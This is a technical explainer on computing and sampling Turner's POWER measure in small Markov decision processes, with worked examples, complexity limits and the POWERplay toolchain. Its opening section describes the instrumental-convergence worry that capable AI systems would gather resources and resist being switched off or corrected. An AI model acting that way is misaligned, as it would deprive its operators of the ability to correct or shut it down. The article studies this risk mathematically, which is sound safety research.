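# Computing and plotting the POWER measure in small Markov decision processes

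## What does POWER measure?

POWER measures how well placed an agent is, in a given situation, to achieve whatever goal it might have. The capital letters distinguish it from the everyday word. The measure applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), simple models of step-by-step decision making that are standard in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act so as to collect reward. A situation scores high if the agent could do well from there under many different goals, and scores lowest if the agent has no choices left.

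Alexander Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) introduced the POWER measure. Over the next two years, Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli reworked the paper into *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the reworked paper as a chapter.

A dispute about goal-directed AI prompted the work. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had all suggested that a capable system would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any final goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In Turner's example, someone who must get quickly to a randomly chosen point on Earth will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. Sceptics replied that the urge to dominate is peculiar to humans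 and that engineers need not build it into a machine. Steven Pinker had argued along these lines in 2015, and in 2019 Yann LeCun, Russell and other well-known researchers debated the matter online. If most goals are best served by staying switched on, Turner argues in the dissertation, operators cannot count on being able to deactivate or correct a system whose goal they got slightly wrong. Testing these claims mathematically requires a definition of power that does not presuppose a particular goal.

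Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Money is an obvious example because it helps with so many goals. Turner and co-authors link this definition to what the philosopher Faridun Sattarov calls the dispositional view, that power is a capacity to bring outcomes about, whether or not anyone exercises it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a closely related definition, the ability to bring about a larger set of outcomes, and notes the parallel. Because POWER measures a capacity, it is a property of a position rather than a course of action. Finding out whether an agent acting optimally would move towards positions with more POWER requires separate calculations. The basic measure also involves only one agent and its surroundings, so it does not cover "power over" other people.

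### A decision process with one decision

An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the defining assumption of an MDP is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

An example MDP has four states: start, A, B and C. At start, the agent has three actions, which lead with certainty to A, B and C respectively. A, B and C are terminal states, which the agent can never leave. A policy assigns one action to every state. This MDP has only three policies, because the agent has a choice only at start.

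So far the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. A reward function gives it one by assigning a number to every state. Each reward function represents one goal the agent might have. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 at start, 0.2 at A, 0.9 at B and 0.5 at C. At every step, the agent collects the reward of the state it occupies. Because it stays in its terminal state for ever, a plain sum of rewards would be infinite for all three policies, so we could not use it to compare them.

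Discounting removes the difficulty. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of reward once for each step of delay, so a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the total is then finite whenever rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted; one with γ near 1 is far-sighted. At γ = 0.9, going to B is worth

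0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.6 + 8.1 = 8.7,

while C comes to 5.1 and A to 2.4. The optimal value of a state is the largest discounted sum obtainable from it for one reward function, here 8.7. For any reward function R in this MDP,

V*(start, γ) = R(start) + γ/(1−γ) · max{R(A), R(B), R(C)}.

The fraction γ/(1−γ) is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, the combined weight of all the steps after the first.

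### From optimal value to POWER

The figure 8.7 applies to only one goal. To score a state without tying it to one goal, Turner averages its optimal value over many reward functions. Nearly all the numbers below use the usual choice, IID uniform rewards, where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Every state's reward then has the same distribution, so any difference between two states' scores must come from where the agent can go from them.

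In the example this average needs only one fact about random numbers. The largest of n independent uniform draws lies below x exactly when all n of them do, which has probability xⁿ. Integrating 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1 gives the expected maximum, 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1). One draw averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. The average optimal value at start is therefore

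1/2 + 3/4 · γ/(1−γ).

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical discussion of these results, describes a state's power "on a first pass" as this average. Turner's measure corrects the average in two ways.

One concerns the leading 1/2. It is the expected reward of the start state, which the agent receives whatever it does, because it is already there. A measure of control should leave it out, so Turner subtracts the current state's reward. Under IID rewards the subtraction takes the same amount from every state and cannot change their order. It matters more when some states have higher expected rewards than others, since a state could otherwise score well simply by being a good place to be standing. (If the agent can stay put, or leave and come back, the state's reward still counts on those later visits. They are a matter of choice.)

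The other correction deals with size. As γ approaches 1, γ/(1−γ) grows without limit and takes the average optimal value with it. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ cancels that growth, and the result is the definition:

**POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

Here E stands for the average over reward functions. After R(s) is subtracted, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). The factor (1−γ)/γ rescales these weights to add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect, starting with the next step. Multiplying by 1−γ keeps POWER finite for far-sighted agents (γ near 1), and dividing by γ keeps all states from scoring about 0 for short-sighted agents (γ near 0). The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but POWER approaches a definite limit at each end, and POWER(s, 1) denotes the limit as γ approaches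 1.

For the start state the calculation now takes one line:

POWER(start, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · 3/4 · γ/(1−γ) = 3/4.

At A, B or C, the agent has only one possible future, with an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, so POWER is 1/2.

| γ | Average optimal value at start | Average optimal value at A | POWER at start | POWER at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
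| 0.9 | 7.25 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 74.75 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The uncorrected averages range from about a half to nearly 75, and at γ = 0.01 they are almost the same for three options as for none. POWER is the same in every row because the example is so simple. The agent makes its only choice immediately and can't change it, so every future step has the same expected reward, and the way γ weights those steps doesn't matter. In most MDPs some choices come later than others, and POWER varies with γ.

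### Maximise first, average afterwards

In the definition of POWER, the agent first picks the best policy for each reward function, and the results are then averaged. This order is easy to get wrong, and the measure depends on it.

Two reward functions are enough to show the difference. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. An agent that knows which one applies goes to A in the first case and B in the second, and averages 0.85 per step. If we average the rewards first, A and B each have a reward of 0.5 and C has 0.4, so the agent can get at most 0.5 per step. With the full uniform distribution, the averaged reward is exactly 1/2 at every state, so all policies are equally good and the score is 1/2 everywhere, whether a state offers few options or many.

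POWER can be pictured with an agent that opens an envelope containing its goal just before its first move. POWER is the score the agent can expect while the envelope is still sealed, given that it will read the goal before acting. If it had to choose with the envelope closed, it would gain nothing from having three options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes power as the expected value of the optimal policy given uncertainty about rewards, which could be misread as meaning one policy chosen under uncertainty. The accompanying formula rules out that reading because the optimal value is inside the expectation, so the policy is optimized for each possible reward function separately.

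So the excess over 1/2 reflects the agent's ability to fit its behaviour to its goal. In an appendix to the later version of the paper, Turner and co-authors illustrate this with suboptimal agents in an environment with five terminal states, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that acts at random regardless of its goal scores the average, which is 1/2 for uniform rewards. One that has learned to reach three of the terminal states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6.

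The same appendix describes how the standard definition of POWER departs from the ordinary meaning of "ability". Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so POWER counts you as able to win, though nobody would ordinarily say you are. The standard measure assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and plans perfectly. This assumption is harmless in a four-state MDP, but it overstates ability in the ordinary sense more and more as environments grow.

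### The scale of the numbers

Turner proves that under IID rewards the minimum POWER is the average reward of a single state, which is 1/2 in the uniform case, and that a state has exactly this POWER when only one future is available from it. The introduction to the 2019 paper describes a deactivated agent as having no power, but in the formalism an agent shut down into a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, which here means no control. States can be compared by the order of their POWER values and the differences between them, but not by ratios, so a state with a POWER of 3/4 does not have 50% more power than one with 1/2.

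The maximum POWER is the expected maximum of one reward draw for every state in the MDP. A state attains it if the agent can reach every state from there in one step and then stay in the state it reaches. With four states and uniform rewards, the maximum is 4/5. The start state in the example falls short, at 3/4, only because the agent cannot stay there. Adding a self-loop, an action that keeps the agent in its current state, would raise its POWER to 4/5.

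Each further permanent option adds less than the one before. Going from one option to two adds 1/6, from two to three adds 1/12, and from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001. In a large MDP, two states can therefore differ by dozens of options and still have POWER values that agree to two decimal places. Simple averages like the one above also don't work in large MDPs, so researchers estimate POWER there by drawing reward functions at random, and they need many draws to detect small differences between states.

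### How far ahead a discount rate reaches

Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, with rewards counted at full value until it ends. The expected total reward is the same as under discounting, and the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This average, called the effective horizon, is about 1 step at γ = 0.01, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99, so γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 describe very different agents.

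The horizon is an average, so steps beyond it still count towards POWER. At γ = 0.9, the first ten future steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight, and at γ = 0.99 the first hundred carry a similar share. At γ = 0.01, the next step carries 99 per cent, so POWER is approximately the expected reward of the best state the agent can reach in one step.

How much a distant state matters therefore depends on the agent's γ. If a terminal state is ten moves away, the nine states on the way there receive the first part of the weight, and the terminal state receives the remaining γ⁹. For an agent with γ = 0.99, that is 91 per cent, so the states on the way hardly matter. At γ = 0.9 it is 39 per cent, and at γ = 0.01 it is about one part in 10¹⁸, so the terminal state has almost no effect.

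## How is POWER computed exactly?

In the four-state example, the agent made a single choice straight away, and POWER was the expected value of the best of three random numbers. That calculation fails once choices come at different times. The agent may then have to pass through a poor state to reach a good one, or turn down a good state now to keep others open. Turner and co-authors use a more general method, which sorts the possible reward functions by the course of action that suits them best. Within each group the agent's payoff is a fixed weighted sum of rewards, and such sums are easy to average. The calculation has five steps:

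1. List the visit distributions available from the state. A visit distribution is the discounted count of how often a policy visits each state.
2. Drop the dominated ones, meaning those that are never strictly best for any reward function.
3. For each visit distribution that remains, write down the linear inequalities that mark out the reward functions for which it is best.
4. Integrate its payoff over that region of reward functions.
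5. Add up the integrals.

The waiting game is small enough to work through by hand. From start, the agent can go to candy or to the wait state. From the wait state, it must go to chocolate or hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states. Let C, W, A and B be the rewards of candy, wait, chocolate and hug.

### Listing the visit distributions

Every reward function has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and always takes the same action in the same state. POWER can therefore be computed from these policies alone, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them. The waiting game has four, because the agent has two actions at start and two at wait.

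If actions are deterministic, each policy produces one fixed sequence of states from a given starting point. Eventually a state repeats, and the agent then follows the same cycle forever. A terminal state is a cycle of length one. The visit distribution is computed by adding γⁿ to the count of whichever state the agent is in after n steps. A state that the agent first enters after t steps and then revisits every k steps has a total count of γᵗ + γᵗ⁺ᵏ + γᵗ⁺²ᵏ + … = γᵗ/(1−γᵏ).

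| Path from start | start | candy | wait | chocolate | hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | 1 | γ/(1−γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then chocolate | 1 | 0 | γ | γ²/(1−γ) | 0 |
| Wait, then hug | 1 | 0 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1−γ) |

The table has three rows for four policies. Two of the policies go to candy and differ only in what the agent would do at wait, a state it never enters, so they share a visit distribution. Every row adds up to 1/(1−γ), the total weight of all time steps. (If actions have uncertain outcomes, the entries are expected counts, and finding them means solving one system of linear equations for each policy.)

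Multiplying each count by the reward of its state and adding up gives the value of the policy. The optimal value is therefore the largest of these sums. After the two corrections in the definition of POWER, the three payoffs are

- C for candy,
- (1−γ)W + γA for waiting and then taking the chocolate,
- (1−γ)W + γB for waiting and then taking the hug.

POWER at start is the expected value of the largest of the three. In any MDP, POWER is likewise the expected maximum of a finite list of weighted averages, one for each visit distribution.

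### Which visit distributions can be dropped

A visit distribution is dominated if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. None of the three distributions in the waiting game is dominated, because each includes more time in one terminal state than the others do. A reward function that gives 1 to that state and 0 to everything else makes that distribution strictly better than the other two. Turner proves that this test works in general.

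A dominated one appears if the agent can also go directly from start to chocolate and can stay in wait forever. If wait has the higher reward, the agent should stay there, and if chocolate has the higher reward, the agent should go there directly. Passing through wait on the way to chocolate gives γ visits to wait and γ²/(1−γ) to chocolate. These counts are a weighted average of the counts for staying in wait forever, with weight 1−γ, and for going directly to chocolate, with weight γ. The detour's payoff is therefore the same weighted average of the other two payoffs. It can't exceed both of them, so the detour is never strictly best.

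Dropping dominated visit distributions from the list does not change the answer. They can tie for best only on a set of reward functions with probability zero, so their integrals are zero. Dropping them saves work, and in some MDPs nearly all of it. A linear programming routine can quickly determine whether a visit distribution is dominated by checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

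### Dividing up the reward functions

A reward function on n states is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, so it corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional cube. With IID uniform rewards, the probability that a reward function falls in some part of the cube is that part's volume. The condition that one payoff is at least as large as another is a linear inequality in the rewards, and it divides the cube along a flat boundary. The reward functions for which a particular visit distribution is best satisfy several such inequalities at once, so they form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. The polytopes for the different visit distributions fill the cube and meet only along their boundaries.

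Turner and co-authors illustrate the inequality with an agent that chooses between two terminal states, with rewards r₂ and r₃. Going to the first is best when r₂ ≥ r₃, which holds on half of the unit square. For a given r₂, r₃ ranges from 0 to r₂, so the integral of r₂ over this half is ∫ r₂ · r₂ dr₂ = 1/3. By symmetry, the other half also contributes 1/3. The total is 2/3, which matches the formula n/(n+1) for the best of n draws, with n = 2.

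The boundaries in the waiting game also depend on γ. Take a reward function with C = 0.7, W = 0.2, A = 0.9 and B = 0.4. At γ = 0.5, waiting and then taking the chocolate has value 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so candy is better. At γ = 0.9, it has value 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83, so chocolate is better. This reward function moves from one region to the other at γ = 5/7. One must therefore redo the integrals for each value of γ or keep γ symbolic throughout the calculation.

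### Integrating over each region

An agent that waits will go on to whichever of chocolate and hug has the higher reward. Its payoff is

Y = (1−γ)W + γ · max(A, B),

and so POWER(start, γ) = E[max(C, Y)].

The integral has four dimensions, one for each of C, W, A and B, but it becomes simple if C is left until last. Suppose that W, A and B are fixed, which makes Y a fixed number y. Candy is best when C lies between y and 1, and the integral of C over that stretch is (1−y²)/2. Waiting is best when C lies between 0 and y. The agent then gets y over a stretch of length y, which comes to y². The two parts add up to (1+y²)/2, so

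POWER(start, γ) = (1 + E[Y²])/2.

What remains is the average of Y². W has an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3. The larger of A and B has an average of 2/3 and an average square of 1/2. Since W is independent of A and B,

E[Y²] = (1−γ)² · 1/3 + 2γ(1−γ) · 1/2 · 2/3 + γ² · 1/2 = 1/3 + γ²/6.

Putting this into the previous formula gives the result:

**POWER(start, γ) = 2/3 + γ²/12**

Direct reasoning gives the same values at both ends of the range of γ. When γ is near 0, only the next state's reward matters, so the agent takes the better of candy and wait, and POWER is close to 2/3. When γ is near 1, only the terminal state's reward matters, and the agent can reach all three terminal states, so POWER is close to 3/4. POWER at wait is 2/3 for every γ, because the agent there chooses immediately between two terminal states, and at candy it is 1/2.

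The separate integrals are informative too.

| Path | Best when | Contribution to POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Candy | C ≥ (1−γ)W + γA and C ≥ (1−γ)W + γB | 1/3 − γ²/12 |
| Wait, then chocolate | A ≥ B and (1−γ)W + γA ≥ C | 1/6 + γ²/12 |
| Wait, then hug | B ≥ A and (1−γ)W + γB ≥ C | 1/6 + γ²/12 |

A path's contribution is the volume of its region times its average payoff there. That average is above 1/2 because the region contains only the reward functions that favour the path. For γ near 0, candy is best for half of all reward functions and pays 2/3 on average when it is best, so it contributes 1/3, which is half of the total. For γ near 1, each of the three terminal states contributes 1/4. The volume alone is the share of reward functions for which a path is optimal, and this share matters for predicting what agents do.

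### Why POWER has no Bellman equation

Nobody computes the optimal value for a single reward function by listing every policy. The usual tool is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max V*(s′),

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that the agent can move to. A computer can start from a rough guess for all states and apply the equation over and over until the numbers settle. This works for MDPs with many thousands of states. A similar equation for POWER would make the integrals unnecessary, but there cannot be one, because the POWER of the next states does not contain enough information.

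The POWER of a state can't be computed from only γ and the POWER of the states it leads to, as two small MDPs show. In both, the agent moves from start to X or Y, and from there to a terminal state. In the first MDP, X and Y lead to the same two terminal states. In the second, X leads to two terminal states and Y leads to two different ones. POWER at X and at Y is 2/3 in both MDPs for every γ. POWER at start is also 2/3 for every γ in the first MDP, but in the second it approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent has four terminal states to choose from.

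The trouble comes from the order of operations discussed earlier. At start, the agent already knows its goal, so it can go to X for some goals and to Y for others. On average, it does better this way than if it always made the same first move. How much better depends on how often X and Y are good for different goals, which can't be determined from the separate averages at X and Y.

A later revision of the paper by Turner and co-authors contains what can be saved of the Bellman equation, an inequality. For uniform rewards and certain outcomes it reads

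POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1−γ)/2 + γ · max POWER(s′, γ).

The right-hand side is the average payoff of an agent that first moves to the next state with the highest POWER, regardless of its goal, and then behaves optimally. An agent that knows its goal from the start can do at least as well. If outcomes are uncertain, the average POWER of the possible next states replaces POWER(s′, γ).

In the waiting game, the next state with the highest POWER is wait, at 2/3, so the lower bound at start is 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.65 and the true value is about 0.734. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches 2/3 and the true value approaches 3/4. The difference of 1/12 is what the agent gains from being able to take the candy when candy has the highest reward.

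Unlike the average optimal value, the full probability distribution of optimal values at a state can be computed from the distributions at later states. If the branches of an MDP never meet, the optimal values on different branches are independent, so the probability that the larger of two lies below a given number is the product of the probabilities that each does. The calculation of E[max(C, Y)] above relied on this independence. In a gridworld, the branches meet almost everywhere, so the optimal values of neighbouring cells depend on the same rewards. One would then have to track their joint distribution, which is as complicated as the original integral.

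### Shortcuts for MDPs with a simple structure

For some states, the integrals are unnecessary. The 2020 version of Turner et al.'s paper has several theorems that give POWER, or relations between POWER values, directly from the MDP's diagram. All of them assume IID rewards, and the one on time-uniform states also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

The most useful theorem covers states where an early choice never restricts a later one. Take all the states that the agent can reach in exactly t steps. If, for every t, they all have the same possible next states, or else are all terminal, the starting state is called time-uniform. At each step the agent can then simply take the best state on offer. POWER is the discounted average of the expected maxima:

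POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ) · (m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …),

where mₜ is the expected maximum of as many draws as there are states within reach in exactly t steps. For uniform rewards, n states give n/(n+1). In one of the paper's examples, the agent can reach two states in one step and three in two steps, and from the third step on there is only one state left. The formula gives

(1−γ)(2/3 + 3γ/4) + γ²/2.

In another example, the agent loops forever, with one, three, two, one and one states to choose from on successive steps. The pattern of terms in the sum repeats every five steps, and the sum still has a closed form. Neither calculation involves inequalities.

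The start state of the waiting game is not time-uniform, because candy is terminal and wait is not. Applying the formula anyway gives 2/3 + γ/12, but the correct value is 2/3 + γ²/12. The error comes from treating the agent as free to take the better of candy and wait on the first step and then the best of all three terminal states on the second, but an agent that has gone to candy can no longer reach the chocolate. Turner proves that the formula never underestimates POWER, so it is an upper bound. In the waiting game it is too high by γ(1−γ)/12, which is at most about 0.02. Together with the lower bound from the previous section, it puts POWER between 0.65 and 0.742 at γ = 0.9, and neither bound requires integration.

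Symmetry also reduces the number of calculations. If the states of an MDP can be relabelled so that s takes the place of s′ and all the connections stay the same, then s and s′ have equal POWER, because relabelling does not change the distribution of IID rewards. In a 3×3 gridworld, the four corners have equal POWER, and so do the four cells in the middle of the sides, which leaves three calculations instead of nine. If every state can trade places with every other, as on a ring where the agent can step either way, POWER is the same everywhere, though symmetry alone does not determine its value. Two states with the same set of possible next states also have equal POWER, even if they are reached from different states.

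Forced delays have a simple rule of their own. Suppose the agent has to pass through a corridor, where each state has only one possible next state, and arrives after ℓ steps at a state s with some choice. Then

POWER(corridor entrance, γ) = (1−γ^ℓ) · 1/2 + γ^ℓ · POWER(s, γ).

The first ℓ steps bring an average reward of 1/2, whatever the agent's goal, and make up 1−γ^ℓ of the total weight. The steps after the corridor make up the remaining γ^ℓ. The result equals the lower bound from the previous section applied ℓ times, because the agent has only one possible move at each step and gains nothing from knowing its goal. A corridor can only lower POWER or leave it unchanged.

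The paper compares two states, one of which involves a one-step delay. From the first, the agent must pass through an intermediate state before choosing among three terminal states. From the second, it chooses between two terminal states immediately. The delay rule gives the first state a POWER of (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4, while the second has a POWER of 2/3. The extra option outweighs the delay only if γ is above 2/3, so even in MDPs this small, the ranking of two states can depend on how far-sighted the agent is.

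### How far exact calculation goes

When no shortcut applies, the integrals quickly become too tedious to do by hand. Logan Smith, one of Turner's co-authors, wrote a program in Mathematica, a computer algebra system, to compute them for small deterministic MDPs with uniform rewards. The program works out the inequalities for each visit distribution, then uses them to compute POWER and the share of reward functions for which each path is optimal. Turner says the code helped significantly in exploring the POWER of different states. It also replaced many fivefold integrals that Turner would otherwise have done on paper.

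The method runs into difficulty even in small gridworlds. In a 3×3 grid where the agent can move to an adjacent cell or stay put, it has three actions in each corner, four in each other edge cell and five in the centre, so there are 3⁴ × 4⁴ × 5 = 103,680 deterministic policies. A 4×4 grid has about 3.3 billion.

These figures overstate the work, because most policies differ only in cells that the agent never enters. Starting from a corner of the 3×3 grid, the 103,680 policies produce 211 different visit distributions, and most of those are dominated. An agent that goes round a cycle of several cells could do at least as well by stopping in the cycle's best cell. A route that comes back alongside a cell it has already visited is also never strictly better than stepping straight across. This is because an agent that can stay put has no reason to move to a cell with a lower optimal value, so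 the optimal value never falls along an optimal route and the agent loses nothing by skipping ahead. Of the 25 visit distributions that remain, one comes from staying in the corner and the other 24 form 12 mirror-image pairs, so symmetry reduces the task to 13 integrals.

Each of those integrals, however, runs over a region of a nine-dimensional cube defined by up to 24 inequalities besides the limits of the cube. The list of surviving visit distributions also grows very quickly with the size of the grid. Any route that never comes back alongside itself is the unique best choice for some reward function, so the list includes every shortest route between opposite corners. There are 6 of these shortest routes in a 3×3 grid, 48,620 in a 10×10 grid, and about 35 billion in a 20×20 grid, before counting routes to any other cell.

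Computing the integrals is a second obstacle, which a better way of listing the regions would not remove. The integral of a weighted sum of rewards over a region equals the region's volume times the value of the sum at its centre of mass, so exact POWER depends on finding volumes of polytopes in many dimensions. Kaibel and Pfetsch survey this problem in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*. For a fixed number of dimensions, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of inequalities. An algorithm can find the corners of the polytope, split it into simplices (the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles), and add up their volumes. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and each additional state can add a dimension to the POWER calculation.

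No algorithm is likely to get round this in general. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved that computing the volume of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient method for that task. *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (2020), a paper on a different kind of model that leads to similar regions, shows that the volume problem remains #P-hard even if no inequality involves more than two variables. Many of the inequalities in small MDPs compare only two rewards, such as r₂ ≥ r₃, but this result means that such a restriction does not remove the difficulty in general.

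Neither result proves that POWER is hard to compute. The regions that arise from MDPs are a special family, and POWER requires only the sum of their integrals, which might be easier to find than each integral separately. Still, no efficient exact method for POWER is in use, and in an early version of the paper, Turner described formal calculations as obviously infeasible for nontrivial environments.

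Approximate answers take much less computation. Kaibel and Pfetsch also describe a randomized algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan that estimates the volume of a polytope to within any chosen percentage, with a probability of at least 3/4. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. POWER can be estimated even more simply by averaging over randomly drawn reward functions, which doesn't require the regions at all.

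## How is POWER estimated by sampling, and how accurate is the estimate?

The sampling method follows the definition of POWER directly. For IID uniform rewards the steps are:

1. Draw N reward functions, each time giving every state its own random number between 0 and 1.
2. For each reward function, compute the optimal value of every state by value iteration, which is explained below.
3. From each state's optimal value, subtract the reward that the same reward function gives to that state.
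4. Multiply the difference by (1−γ)/γ.
5. For each state, average the N results.

Step 4 gives one reward function's contribution to the POWER of one state. Like POWER, this contribution is a weighted average of rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. Step 2 takes nearly all the computing time.

### Value iteration

Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. The program starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, it updates every state using the previous round's values for the states the agent can move to. If an action has uncertain outcomes, the program uses the average value of the possible next states. After k rounds, the value of a state is the largest discounted reward that an agent starting there could collect in k steps, counting the current one.

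The table shows this process for the waiting game, using the same reward function as before (candy 0.7, wait 0.2, chocolate 0.9, hug 0.4), with a reward of 0.5 at start and γ = 0.9.

| Round | Value of candy | Value of wait | Value of start | Contribution to POWER at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.133 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 3.19 | 0.299 |
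| 20 | 6.15 | 7.21 | 6.88 | 0.708 |
| 67 | 6.99 | 8.29 | 7.96 | 0.829 |
| Limit | 7.00 | 8.30 | 7.97 | 0.830 |

From round 2 to round 5, the value of start comes from going to candy, because the chocolate can't make up for the low reward at wait over so few steps. From round 6 on, waiting is better, and the contribution climbs towards the exact payoff of 0.83.

Stopping after k rounds leaves out every reward from step k onwards. Those steps have a total weight of γᵏ/(1−γ), which becomes γᵏ⁻¹ after multiplying by POWER's scaling factor, (1−γ)/γ. No reward exceeds 1, so the error in POWER is at most γᵏ⁻¹. The number of rounds needed therefore rises steeply as the agent becomes more far-sighted (γ closer to 1).

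| γ | Rounds for an error of at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 689 |
| 0.999 | 6,906 |

When every state's value starts at zero, this error always makes POWER too low, and drawing more reward functions does not reduce it. Starting every state at 1/(2(1−γ)) instead, the value of receiving 1/2 at every step, halves the largest possible error, but this saves only 69 rounds at γ = 0.99.

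Programs often stop iterating once the values barely change between rounds. *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox*, the documentation of the Python library pymdptoolbox, describes a rule that compares the largest change in the value function with a chosen threshold. The remaining error in the optimal values can be much larger than the last change. At γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 0.099. POWER's scaling factor cancels this magnification exactly, so if no value moved by more than 0.001 in the last round, the truncation error in POWER is at most 0.001.

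The same documentation warns users not to assume convergence at γ = 1. Since POWER varies continuously with γ and has a limit as γ approaches 1, a program can use a discount rate such as 0.999 instead.

### POWERplay

The published heat maps of POWER come from POWERplay, an open-source Python toolchain that Edouard Harris and colleagues built at Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded. It began as an internal research tool. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*, an index of forum posts on the subject, dates its release announcement to 24 October 2022.

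Given an MDP, a discount rate and a distribution of reward functions, POWERplay estimates POWER for every state and can draw the results as heat maps or animations. In the published experiments, it drew IID uniform rewards and solved each reward function by value iteration. POWERplay also handles some two-agent settings. The release includes functions that rerun the experiments behind the published figures, and the results of finished experiments, which bring the download to about 500 megabytes. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) mention hundreds of experiments in *Instrumental convergence* but had room to describe only a handful.

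### How many reward functions are enough?

Two runs with different random draws give different estimates. Turner bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent random numbers that stay within a fixed range. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n contributions misses the true POWER by ε or more is at most

2 · e^(−2nε²).

Setting this bound to 5 per cent with ε = 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 reward functions. Each further decimal place of precision multiplies this number by a hundred, so an error of at most 0.001 would take about 1.8 million.

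The inequality requires the sampled reward functions to be independent of each other, but the rewards of different states within a reward function can be dependent. It also holds for rewards in any other bounded range, though the number of samples needed grows as the square of the range's width. The same samples can be used to estimate optimality probability, the share of reward functions for which a given action is optimal. Turner proves that the same bound applies to this estimate, even if rewards are unbounded.

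The formula does not include the number of states. A larger MDP makes each reward function slower to solve, but for any fixed γ below 1 the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Sampling therefore remains practical in gridworlds where the exact integrals are infeasible. Turner conjectures that POWER itself can be computed efficiently, but offers no proof.

The guarantee covers only one state at a time, but a heat map shows many. To be 95 per cent confident that all 31 cells of a maze are within 0.01 of their true values, one can divide the 5 per cent chance of failure among the cells, which raises the requirement to about 35,600 reward functions. The requirement grows slowly with the number of states, reaching about 52,800 for 961 states.

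In practice, far fewer samples are usually enough, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the contributions. *Derivatives of the Stochastic Growth Rate* (2010), which applies the inequality to a different random average, notes that it gives essentially the same bound as a normal approximation with a standard deviation of half the range, which would be 0.5 here. In the waiting game at γ = 1, each contribution is the largest of three uniform draws, with a variance of 3/5 − (3/4)² = 0.0375 and a standard deviation of only 0.194. The standard error, or typical error of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. With 10,000 reward functions it is 0.0019. An error of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,440 reward functions, roughly a thirteenth of Hoeffding's figure.

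The standard deviation is rarely known in advance, but a program can compute it from the contributions it has already collected. *Derivatives of the Stochastic Growth Rate* suggests this as an alternative and notes that the resulting error bound is tighter but not strictly valid for a finite number of samples unless their distribution is normal. This limitation matters little with thousands of contributions that all lie between 0 and 1.

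The waiting game can also be used to test POWERplay or any home-made program, since its exact POWER is known. At γ = 0.9, an estimate from 10,000 reward functions should be within about 0.005 of 0.734 at start and 0.667 at wait. A larger error probably means there is a mistake in the code.

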